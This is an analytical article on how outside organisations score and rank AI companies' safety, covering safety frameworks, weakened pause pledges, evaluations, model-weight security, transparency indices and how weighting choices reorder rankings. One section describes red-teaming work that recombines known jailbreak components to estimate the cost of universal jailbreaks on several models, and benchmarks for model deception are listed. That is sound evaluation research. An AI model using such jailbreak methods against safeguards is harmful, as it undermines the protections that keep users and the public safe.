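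Promises to pause are harder to score, because companies have changed them instead of openly breaking them. In its Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now cite conditions that depend on competitors.

Anthropic explained its change at length. It used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless its protections kept the risk acceptable, but it removed that language from version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now separates the measures it will take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It still commits to keeping its existing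 protections, but now only recommends security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model's parameters.

The second version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor reached one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong future protections that it could loosen, while it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

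Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. The first was that less responsible companies could take the lead if it stopped alone. The second was that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive protections or even a pause. To compensate, Anthropic now promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, including its reasons for going ahead with its models. It also publishes a list of safety goals, though it says these are not hard commitments.

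Other companies also make allowances for competitors. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists six that consider how much risk their models add relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. This can make sense because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But if every company measures itself against the others, a company that lowers its standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs.

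Of the four companies that weakened their commitments to pause, only Google DeepMind got a lower grade for safety frameworks. Its grade fell from C+ to C between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, while OpenAI stayed at C+, Anthropic rose from C+ to B- and Meta rose from D+ to C-. The companies had published fuller frameworks in the meantime, and pausing was only one of many things the reviewers considered. The panel had also gained a member, so small changes in grade may mean little.

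Some people would say that a lab that weakens a strong promise should rank below one that never made it, because weakening the promise does harm that the other lab has not done. People rely on such promises, and Williams and Freund report that some lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the pause was binding. A promise also constrains a company only if dropping it has consequences, and a scorer who ignores the retreat reduces them. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that they will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken theirs without publishing more in return.

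On the other hand, the lab that never promised may have no protections to show, while Anthropic kept its existing ones. If scorers punish companies for weakening promises but not for staying silent, a company can best protect its reputation by promising nothing. Williams and Freund, who had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, disliked its change at first but came to think that being honest about constraints was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow.

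Much depends on how far the retreat should reduce confidence in the lab's other promises. Suppose that the framework of Alder, one of our fictional labs, was worth 8 out of 10 before it weakened a promise and is worth 6 now. Birch's has always been worth 2, and Birch is certain to do the little it has promised. If we multiply each mark by the chance that the lab will follow its framework, Alder falls behind only if its chance is below one in three:

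$$6p < 2 \quad \text{when} \quad p < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If a lab openly drops one commitment and explains why, we have some reason to doubt its other commitments, but probably not much. It would be more worrying if a lab deleted a threshold soon after its own model had exceeded it and gave no explanation. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of changes with their reasons, which would help scorers tell these cases apart.

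### Why labs' own test results are hard to compare

Labs publish many results from the tests that their frameworks rely on, but comparing them rarely reveals whose model is more dangerous.

Labs set different thresholds for the same danger, so two labs with identical models could truthfully report different results. Several labs watch for models that could greatly speed up AI research, because other dangers could then arrive before anyone had prepared for them. One of OpenAI's thresholds is a leap between model generations in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Google DeepMind used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, but now refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A model that tripled the speed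 of research would pass a twofold threshold but fall well short of a fivefold one, even before allowing for the different baseline years.

Labs also differ in how hard they try to draw out what a model can do, a process testers call elicitation. A tester might ask a model to do a task once, or might give it tools, many attempts and extra training for the task. Suppose Alder gives its model all three and finds it can complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks, while Birch has its model try each task once and reports 15%. Birch's model could still be more capable than Alder's.

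Safety evaluations should measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so SaferAI wants companies to justify why their elicitation matches an attacker's efforts. For example, a company can test a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, in case an attacker finds a way to remove the refusals. OpenAI scored 90% on this criterion, and five of the 12 companies scored 0%.

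Some of the evidence comes from surveys rather than tests of the model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used survey responses in its argument about whether its models could automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raises two problems that a reader couldn't see from Anthropic's conclusion alone. It cites METR's earlier research on how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it.

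Outside testers can help, but they depend on the labs for access. None of the 12 companies commits in its framework to letting outside testers write up their findings without interference. FLI now asks companies about their financial and governance ties to each tester, so reviewers can consider how independent the testing was as well as how much was done.

### Credit for testing and credit for results

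A scorer can credit a lab for running a good test or for getting a good result. FLI largely separates the two, scoring tests under risk assessment and results under current harms. Alibaba Cloud got an F for risk assessment, even though FLI described its performance on safety benchmarks as stronger than expected.

Giving credit only for results, like counting incidents, rewards labs for not looking for dangers. If Alder tests its model for twenty dangers and finds two, while Birch tests for five and finds none, Birch has the cleaner record but knows nothing about the other fifteen. If labs get credit only for testing, one could earn top marks for documenting a serious danger even if it then released the model.

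It would be more useful to know what a lab did after a bad result, such as delaying the release, strengthening its safeguards or restricting who could use the model. Outsiders can at least check whether a lab has committed to acting on its results. FLI faulted xAI for having no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a deployment decision, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

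### Outside comparisons of models

Some of these difficulties disappear when one organisation runs the same tests on every model. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, does this on its AI Dashboard. The dashboard's Risk Index averages a model's scores on six tests and ranks models on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the tests:

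| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set) | How useful a model is for biology questions with both peaceful and harmful uses |
| Agent Red Teaming | Resistance to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards |
| Humanity's Last Exam (miscalibration) | Overconfidence on difficult academic questions |
| MASK | How easily pressure can make a model give answers it knows to be false |
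| Machiavelli | Strategic deception in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | Intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games |

When the dashboard launched in late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked safest, with a score of 33.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the capability rankings but came ninth on risk. Both companies have since released newer models, so these standings are mostly of historical interest.

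The Risk Index gives very different failings equal weight. If a model becomes 12 points worse on the virology test and 12 points better on the overconfidence test, its average does not change, although most people would consider it more dangerous. The tests also put models in artificial situations, and a model that behaves ruthlessly in an adventure game might not do so when managing somebody's email.

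*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which the research nonprofit FAR.AI published on 29 July 2026, makes a narrower comparison, measuring safeguards in dollars. FAR.AI's researchers split known jailbreaks into components and built a toolkit that automatically recombines them into new attacks. They then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions.

FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks. A model's score is the estimated cost of finding one with the toolkit. The table below shows FAR.AI's results alongside SaferAI's scores for the measures against misuse in each company's framework.

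| Company | SaferAI's score for measures against misuse | Model FAR.AI tested | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| OpenAI | 40% | GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 40% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| xAI | 19% | Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains; $24 for cyber alone |

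Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same score for their written frameworks, but breaking Google's model cost less than a fortieth as much as breaking either of the other two companies' models. Timing could explain part of the difference, since SaferAI scored frameworks from 2025. The wording may also matter, because Google DeepMind describes measures that it "may include" once a model reaches a danger threshold, so we can learn little from its framework about the defences on a model it sells today.

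The $14,000 figure is a lower bound, so the results don't establish whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's model has better safeguards. FAR.AI also says its results do not certify any model as secure. It did not test every known attack, and its main figures are for a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise in jailbreaking increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

Google and xAI could probably close much of the gap. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack, and other developers already use defences against all of them. That makes a poor score more damning, because it suggests the company hasn't done work its competitors have shown to be possible. It also means the ranking could change quickly.

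### Why a model's score is not a company's score

FAR.AI tested only one model from each of four companies, so its results should not be read as a ranking of the companies. A company may offer several models at once, and an attacker can choose whichever is easiest to exploit. Suppose that Alder's newest model costs $14,000 to jailbreak but last year's model, which is still on sale, costs $500. If the older model is capable enough to help the attacker, testing only the newest one would overstate the cost of breaking Alder's safeguards by a factor of 28.

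Model scores also leave out most of what a company does. Neither the Center for AI Safety nor FAR.AI measures how well a company protects its models' parameters from theft, how it uses unreleased models internally, or whether anyone can overrule a chief executive who wants to launch a model. The scores still matter, because it would be odd to call a company safe if a stranger could get its model's help with a chemical weapon for less than the price of a restaurant meal.

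One solution is to make model tests a small part of a company's score. FLI does this by making the Center for AI Safety's tests one of nine indicators in its current harms domain. FLI looks at each company's flagship model, so it could miss a weakness in an older or cheaper one.

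## Scoring security and transparency

Companies publish their safety frameworks, and outsiders can test their models, but companies rarely describe how they guard their models' parameters. Weak security can undo a company's careful work in other areas of safety, but anyone scoring security has to rely on what companies choose to disclose.

### What outsiders can see of model-weight security

Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments used 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of them on model-weight security. The 16 companies averaged 17% on those three, their lowest average on any of the eight commitments, and 11 of them scored zero.

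| Company | Describes security practices for model parameters | Describes an insider-threat programme | Limits access to staff who need it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Meta | No | No | No | 0% |

OpenAI had written about secure research environments and a system that controls which staff can reach sensitive resources. Anthropic had an insider-risk programme and was introducing controls that require two people to act together. Meta said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started.

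Even yes-or-no items required judgement. Two researchers scored all the items separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team then discussed the rest. Anthropic missed its third security point because its policy described tools for managing access but did not specify that they restricted access to model parameters. Google got the same point for limiting access to staff with a business need, although the published reason does not mention model parameters either. With that point, Anthropic would have scored 25 out of 30 across the whole study and tied with OpenAI for first place.

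The 17% average depends on how the researchers scored Palantir, a data-analysis company that, to their knowledge, does not develop frontier models. In the paper's summary, Palantir is among the 11 companies that scored zero. In the detailed results, it gets full marks by default because it has no frontier model to protect, and this raises the average to 23%.

Meta's zero is also hard to interpret. Anyone could download Llama 3.3, its flagship model at the time, so nobody needed to steal it. The commitment covers proprietary and unreleased models, so Meta still had models to protect, but its score is weaker evidence about the danger of theft than OpenAI's.

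FLI cannot see what companies spend on security, so it looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. That is a different subject, because a lab could thoroughly test whether its model can hack a bank and still keep the model's parameters on a poorly guarded server.

FLI's reviewers get some evidence about security from the safety frameworks. They credited Google DeepMind with making sound use of security levels from RAND, a research organisation. RAND's five levels range from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states. Labs that name the same level are promising to stop the same kind of thief, so their promises are easier to compare, but a promise is not evidence that a lab has reached that level.

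More companies now say something about their defences. In the 2025 transparency index by Wan and colleagues, 8 of 13 companies disclosed measures against theft of their flagship model. The researchers say the index itself led some companies to publish this information. Their result is not directly comparable with the White House study, because they scored a different group of companies and used one security indicator instead of three. They also gave the point for describing the measures, regardless of their strength.

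### What to do when a lab says nothing

A scorer who finds no evidence on an item can count it as zero, leave it out of the average, or use the average score of the labs that did disclose. These choices can produce different rankings.

This example uses the two fictional labs from earlier and adds a third, Cedar. Alder still has 9 for its framework and 7 for its evaluations, but it now publishes nothing about security. Birch has 5 for its framework, 6 for its evaluations and 6 for security. Cedar has 8, 9 and 6 on the same indicators, which all have equal weight.

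| Treatment of Alder's missing mark | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | 5.33 | 5.67 | 7.67 | Cedar, Birch, Alder |
| Leave it out | 8.00 | 5.67 | 7.67 | Alder, Cedar, Birch |
| Fill in the other labs' average (6) | 7.33 | 5.67 | 7.67 | Cedar, Alder, Birch |

Alder comes last, first or second, although its conduct and the evidence are the same each time.

These rules also give labs different incentives to disclose or hide information. Counting a missing mark as zero encourages a lab to publish anything that might earn it a point. If the scorer leaves missing marks out, a lab gains by hiding whatever it does worst. Cedar could withdraw its security information, raise its average from 7.67 to 8.50 and overtake Alder. If the scorer fills in the average instead, any lab with a below-average mark gains by hiding it. Once the weakest labs hide their marks,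 the average of the remaining marks rises, and labs that used to be above it have a reason to hide theirs too.

In the White House study, Wang and colleagues gave Amazon and Meta 20 points out of 30 each. Amazon got one of the three security points and Meta got none. If we leave out the security items for which the researchers did not find enough evidence, Meta moves ahead of Amazon because it had shown evidence for fewer of them. Meta then has 20 out of 27, or 74%, and Amazon has 20 out of 28, or 71%.

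An item can also be missing because it does not apply. The study has four indicators for watermarking and tracing AI-generated audio and images. Anthropic made no models that produce either, so it got all four points by default. Leaving these indicators out would lower its score from 80.0% to 76.9% and its lead over Google from 3.3 percentage points to about 0.3. Counting them as zeros would make no sense, since Anthropic had no AI-generated audio or images to watermark.

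When an item does apply but the evidence is missing, a scorer can show the range of possible results instead of a single number. Alder's true security mark must be between 0 and 10, so its composite score is between 5.33 and 8.67. Alder ranks above Birch if its true security mark is more than 1, and above Cedar if it is more than 7. A reader who knows only that Alder has some security can therefore be fairly confident that it belongs above Birch, but has no good reason to put it above Cedar.

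A better guess about the missing mark depends on why labs stay silent. Suppose that half of all labs do well on some item, that a share $d$ of those labs publish convincing evidence, and that the other half have none to publish. The chance that a silent lab does well is then

$$P(\text{does well} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{1-d}{2-d}$$

A company gives up little by publishing a good whistleblowing policy, so $d$ might be 90%. In that case a silent lab has only a 9% chance of having a good policy, and a score of zero is close to right. But a lab with good security may keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. If only 30% of labs with good security publish evidence of it, a silent lab still has a 41% chance of having good security. A scorer who gives zero in both cases treats silence about security as much stronger evidence than it is.

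### What the transparency index measures

Some scorers measure disclosure for its own sake. For the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does after release.

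Seven companies wrote their own transparency reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, with help from an AI agent that searched for public documents. Two researchers scored each item separately, and the companies could then correct or add to the evidence. Companies gained almost 10 points on average at this stage, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. Some of the differences between companies' scores therefore reflect how much effort they put into dealing with the scorers.

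IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared last place with 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all scored between 26 and 46. Anthropic disclosed almost everything that OpenAI did and more besides, with only two exceptions, one of which was a programme that pays people for reporting flaws in its AI. The scores on individual topics differ more widely:

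| Topic | IBM | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its training data | 100% | 25% | 8% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Computing power, energy and water | 100% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| Risks | 100% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Measures to reduce the model's risks | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Monitoring after release | 100% | 57% | 71% | 43% | 29% | 0% |

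IBM got all 34 points for what goes into its model, while Anthropic and OpenAI got at most three each. At least 31 points of IBM's lead over each of them therefore come from subjects such as data sources, training costs and water use. People have good reasons to want this information, but it is of little use for judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The three companies have the same score on measures to reduce risk, so IBM's lead is not a reason to conclude that it is the safest of them.

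Companies also have reasons for secrecy that have little to do with safety. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from discussing their training data, and that companies may see their computing resources as a competitive advantage. IBM may have less to lose from disclosure than a frontier lab. It put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, and a small model may also have fewer dangerous capabilities to control.

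The White House study is a useful check on IBM's result, because Wang and colleagues gave IBM zero for both model-weight security and red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it). Their evidence ends in 2024, so IBM may have improved or published more since then. Even so, a company can be very open overall without showing that it does well in the areas that matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

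IBM's openness still has some value for safety. It was the only company to release a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. Wan and colleagues counted an evaluation as reproducible only if it came with its code and prompts, which let researchers rerun the test instead of trusting the company's summary.

### Why the average fell

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, introduced 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones. They also made several indicators stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

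The index also included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and all three scored below the average. In 2024 every company in the index submitted its own report, but in 2025 only seven did.

Comparing only companies that appeared in both years removes one of these problems. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. They all faced the same new indicators, so the stricter standard alone does not explain well why Meta lost so much more than Amazon. Mistral's fall is harder to interpret because it stopped submitting its own report, whereas Meta submitted one in both years. Some companies also stopped publishing certain information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the energy and computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

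### How transparency counts twice

Transparency is often a domain of its own in overall safety rankings, and companies also need it to earn marks in the other domains. FLI gives information sharing one sixth of the total weight. It also scores disclosure in other domains, including how openly a company explains its methods for drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities and whether it publishes its whistleblowing policy.

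Taking information sharing out of the ranking would remove only the first effect. Suppose that a scorer uses six equally weighted domains and that one of them is transparency. Let $q$ be the mark that a lab's practices deserve in the other five, and let $d$ be the share of those practices that it discloses. If undisclosed practices earn nothing and the transparency mark is $10d$, then

$$\text{composite score} = \frac{5dq + 10d}{6}$$

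Suppose Birch has better practices than Alder, with $q = 8$ against Alder's 6, but discloses only 50% of them while Alder discloses 90%. Alder leads by 6.00 to 4.17. Removing the transparency domain narrows the gap by only about a quarter, so Alder still leads by 5.40 to 4.00 despite its worse practices.

In FLI's Summer 2026 edition, the grades for information sharing put the nine companies in the same order as their overall scores, apart from ties. Anthropic has a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a B-, and Meta has a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI each have a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral have a D-. This could mean that disclosure drives the overall ranking, or that careful companies tend to be open. FLI acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control most of the information it sees.

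Its survey shows how disclosure can affect several domains. The questions cover topics that companies often leave out of public documents, including whistleblowing, outside testing and internal use of models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first time xAI had not answered since the first edition. Answering gives the reviewers more evidence and also counts as an indicator in itself.

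The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. Most of them would probably have ranked high anyway, since they had also published more elsewhere. But Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, so even a slight benefit from answering could have decided which of them came fifth.

### Whether silence should cost a lab points

Giving no credit for undisclosed safety avoids rewarding companies for good practices they may not have. When a company doesn't disclose its tests, outsiders can't find mistakes in them or notice that it has stopped running them. A company that wants credit can usually get it by publishing more, which may prompt others to do the same.

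Wang and colleagues also defend scoring companies on what they publish because the White House commitments were public and companies had themselves spoken in favour of transparency. They argue that it was therefore reasonable to expect companies to show what they had done. But only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing evidence and still scored badly.

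The principle that only verifiable safety should earn credit is harder to defend given how scorers apply it. FLI says that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A lab can therefore earn marks for safety measures that nobody outside has checked, while a lab with the same measures and no report earns nothing. A public report is some evidence of safety, because a company that makes a false statement in public risks being caught, but it is much weaker evidence than independent verification.

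Scoring by disclosure can also reward paperwork. In the White House study, Google got the point for reporting its model's limitations because of a short section at the end of a technical report. OpenAI described several safety challenges in its report on the o1 model but did not get the point, because the researchers did not consider this a comprehensive account of the model's limitations. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to a forum on AI safety because they had joined a consortium set up by the US government. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

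Companies may also disclose information to governments rather than to the public. Chinese rules require AI companies to file information about their algorithms with regulators and to carry out security assessments before releasing some products. FLI explains these rules to its reviewers and suggests they may be part of the reason Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments. A company that discloses much more to its government than to the public could look careless to a scorer who reads only public documents.

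Publishing too much about a security defence can help an attacker get around it. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they note that each of their three security items was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more. Anthropic and Google also disclosed enough about their measures against theft to earn the point from Wan and colleagues, even though both companies cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Disclosing that a lab has an insider-threat programme gives a thief little help, unless the lab also lists the behaviour that triggers an alert.

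A scorer can ask for the first kind of information without demanding the second. For the second, an independent auditor could inspect a lab's defences in private and publish only a conclusion, such as which of RAND's levels the lab had reached. According to FLI, Anthropic's safety framework commits it to third-party audits, and an Illinois law, SB 315, includes requirements for independent audits. Whether such audits would help a ranking depends on what the auditors examine and publish. An audit that only checks whether a company followed its own procedures could give a top score to a lab whose procedures are too weak to stop a competent thief.

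## How the choice of weights changes the order

Even a scorer who had inspected every lab's defences would have to decide how much weight to give security compared with, say, testing. Only some changes in weight alter the order of a published ranking, and we can often tell which ones by recalculating the weighted averages from the published scores.

### What decides the gap between two labs

Suppose that a ranking has $n$ domains, that the weights $w_1$ to $w_n$ add up to 1, and that labs $A$ and $B$ have marks $a_1$ to $a_n$ and $b_1$ to $b_n$. Subtracting $B$'s composite score, $S_B$, from $A$'s, $S_A$, gives

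$$S_A - S_B = w_1(a_1 - b_1) + w_2(a_2 - b_2) + \dots + w_n(a_n - b_n)$$

One lab's overall lead over another is the weighted sum of its leads in each domain, with a deficit counting as a negative lead. A domain in which the two labs have the same mark adds nothing to the gap, whatever its weight. If $A$ dominates $B$, none of the terms is negative, so no choice of non-negative weights can put $B$ in front. If each lab leads in at least one domain, changing the weights can reverse their order.

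How easily a change in weights alters the order depends on the size of the leads, both overall and in each category. Suppose Alder leads Birch by one point out of 100 overall, with a 12-point lead on governance and an 8-point deficit on risk analysis. Each percentage point of weight moved from governance to risk analysis reduces Alder's overall lead by 0.2 points, so moving five percentage points produces a tie.

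We can also ask how much weight a single domain would need. If Birch leads by $g$ in one domain and trails by an average of $r$ in the others, which share the remaining weight equally, the labs tie when that one domain has a weight of

$$w = \frac{r}{r + g}$$

Birch leads by 1 in its best domain and trails by an average of 3 in the others, so it ties only if its best domain gets 75% of the weight.

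### Small leads in SaferAI's scores

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33% in the December 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues, about the same margin as Alder's over Birch. Anthropic's marks for pausing could account for the whole lead, but so could its 75% for having an executive who is responsible for risk. Three other companies, not including OpenAI, got 25% for mentioning a similar role. A difference of about 70 points on one criterion adds a point to the overall gap if that criterion has 1.4% of the weight, and the average weight across the 65 criteria is 1.5%.

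Changing the weights within a single dimension can also reorder companies, as an earlier set of SaferAI scores shows. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists these scores, from July 2025, for five companies on risk analysis and evaluation. Setting a risk tolerance, or stating how much risk the company will accept, counted for 35% of that dimension. From the published figures, we can estimate each company's score on the remaining 65% and then recalculate the results with the two parts weighted equally.

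| Company | Setting a risk tolerance | Remaining criteria (calculated) | Published score, tolerance at 35% | Tolerance at 50% (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24% | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| OpenAI | 16% | 44% | 34% | 30% |
| Google DeepMind | 3% | 46% | 31% | 25% |
| xAI | 57% | 17% | 31% | 37% |
| Anthropic | 7% | 36% | 26% | 22% |

xAI shares third place in the published scores but would come first if risk tolerance had more than about 44% of the weight. Google DeepMind would come first if it had less than about 15%, although rounding in the published scores makes that figure imprecise. Neither weighting is absurd. Someone might put most of the weight on risk tolerance because thresholds mean little unless a company has said what level of risk they are meant to prevent. Someone else might put most of it on the thresholds because they are what would actually stop a release.

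These scores show how sensitive a ranking can be to the choice of weights, but they are too old to tell us where the companies stand today. xAI rewrote its framework in August 2025, and by December every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The December scores are also out of date, because Anthropic has issued four new versions of its policy since the one SaferAI assessed, most recently on 26 May 2026.

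### The FLI grades under other weights

The Summer 2026 index covers more ground. FLI awarded these grades in its six equally weighted domains:

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
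| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher grade in every domain than any of the other six companies, so no choice of weights for these domains could bring Meta, or any company below it, into the top three.

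Anthropic leads OpenAI in five of FLI's six domains. The exception is risk assessment, where both have a C+ but FLI says OpenAI leads because it ran a broader set of evaluations and used a more varied group of outside testers. How much weight risk assessment would need to put OpenAI first depends on the size of that lead, and the letter grades give only an upper limit. FLI's published totals are consistent with rounding down, so that a C+ covers scores from 2.3 up to but not including 2.7. If so, OpenAI's lead is less than 0.4.

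The overall gap of 0.38 is an average over six domains, so Anthropic's leads minus its deficit add up to 6 × 0.38 = 2.28. If its deficit in risk assessment is 0.4, its leads in the other five domains add up to 2.68, an average of 0.54. The two companies then tie when risk assessment has a weight of

$$\frac{0.54}{0.54 + 0.40} \approx 57\%$$

This is the most favourable case for OpenAI. If its lead is only 0.2, it needs a weight of 71% on testing. Someone could defend a weight that high by arguing that a lab can't manage the danger if it doesn't know what its models can do. But they would also have to accept that security, governance and everything else together matter less than testing.

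Google DeepMind is in a similar position behind OpenAI. The two have the same grade for current harms, so Google DeepMind could be ahead by up to 0.3 in that category. Even then, current harms would need at least 56% of the weight for Google DeepMind to rank second.

Fourth place is less secure. Meta is well ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, but they beat it by a full grade on current harms. Based on the published totals and the same assumption about rounding, Meta would lose fourth place once the weight on current harms passed a point somewhere between 38% and 49%, with the other five domains still weighted equally. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager might easily give current harms half the weight, which would put both Chinese companies above Meta.

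Someone who cares only about catastrophes might go the other way and remove current harms from the index. On the letter grades alone, xAI would then rise from seventh to fifth. But the letters are too coarse to settle it, and the published totals leave the matter open. xAI's total of 0.65 means that its six domain scores add up to 3.90. Its F for current harms could be anything from 0 up to 0.7, so its other five scores add up to between 3.20 and 3.90, and their average is between 0.64 and 0.78. The same calculation for the companies around it gives:

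| Company | Average without current harms, from letter grades | Possible range, from published totals |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.12 | 1.38–1.44 |
| xAI | 0.54 | 0.64–0.78 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.48 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Z.ai | 0.34 | 0.66–0.72 |

The ranges for xAI, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai overlap, so any of the three could come fifth. A lower score for current harms would strengthen xAI's claim to fifth place, because more of its total must then have come from the other domains. xAI would certainly be fifth if that score was below about 0.3, which would mean that most reviewers who graded it on current harms gave it an F. That seems likely given what they wrote about Grok, but the letter grade doesn't prove it.

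The middle of the table was even tighter in the Winter 2025 edition, published in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute scored xAI at 1.17, Z.ai at 1.12, Meta at 1.10, DeepSeek at 1.02 and Alibaba Cloud at 0.98, so only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth. Meta's rise from sixth to fourth by the following summer was therefore less significant than it sounds, since it had been only 0.07 points behind fourth place. xAI's fall to seventh was more substantial, because its score dropped by almost half. In early December 2026, the institute still listed Summer 2026 as its current index.

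### Combining scores from different sources

Many people who ask which lab is safest have a shorter list in mind than FLI's, such as frameworks, evaluations, security and transparency. No single scoring covers all four well. FLI's grades can supply three of them, using its risk assessment domain for evaluations and its information sharing domain for transparency. For security, the study of the White House commitments by Wang and colleagues has percentages for all four of the best-known American labs. Dividing FLI's grade values by their maximum of 4.3 puts everything on a scale of 0 to 100:

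| Company | Frameworks | Evaluations | Security | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 63 | 53 | 67 | 77 |
| OpenAI | 53 | 53 | 67 | 63 |
| Google | 47 | 53 | 33 | 63 |
| Meta | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The FLI and security scores in the table are not fully comparable. FLI's evidence runs to June 2026, but the security evidence stops in December 2024. FLI's scores are converted from a panel's letter grades, while the security scores come from three yes-or-no items, so a company can only score 0, 33, 67 or 100 on security. FLI graded Google DeepMind, whereas the security study scored Google as a whole.

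We can still see how different weights change the order. The first row below counts the four subjects equally. Each other row gives half the weight to one subject and splits the rest equally among the other three.

| Weights | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 65 | 59 | 49 | 25 |
| Half to evaluations | 61 | 57 | 51 | 27 |
| Half to security | 66 | 62 | 44 | 17 |
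| Half to transparency | 69 | 60 | 54 | 27 |

No choice of weights changes the order, because each company in the table of marks scores at least as well as the next one on every subject. The weights affect only the size of the gaps between companies. Google is 7 points behind OpenAI when evaluations have half the weight and 18 points behind when security has half.

Small changes in the evidence would affect the order more than any of these weightings. OpenAI and Anthropic each missed one of the three security points. If OpenAI had got its missing point, its security mark would be 100 and it would lead Anthropic by 67 to 65 with equal weights. If Anthropic had also got its missing point, it would lead again. First place could therefore depend on a sentence or two in a company document from 2024.

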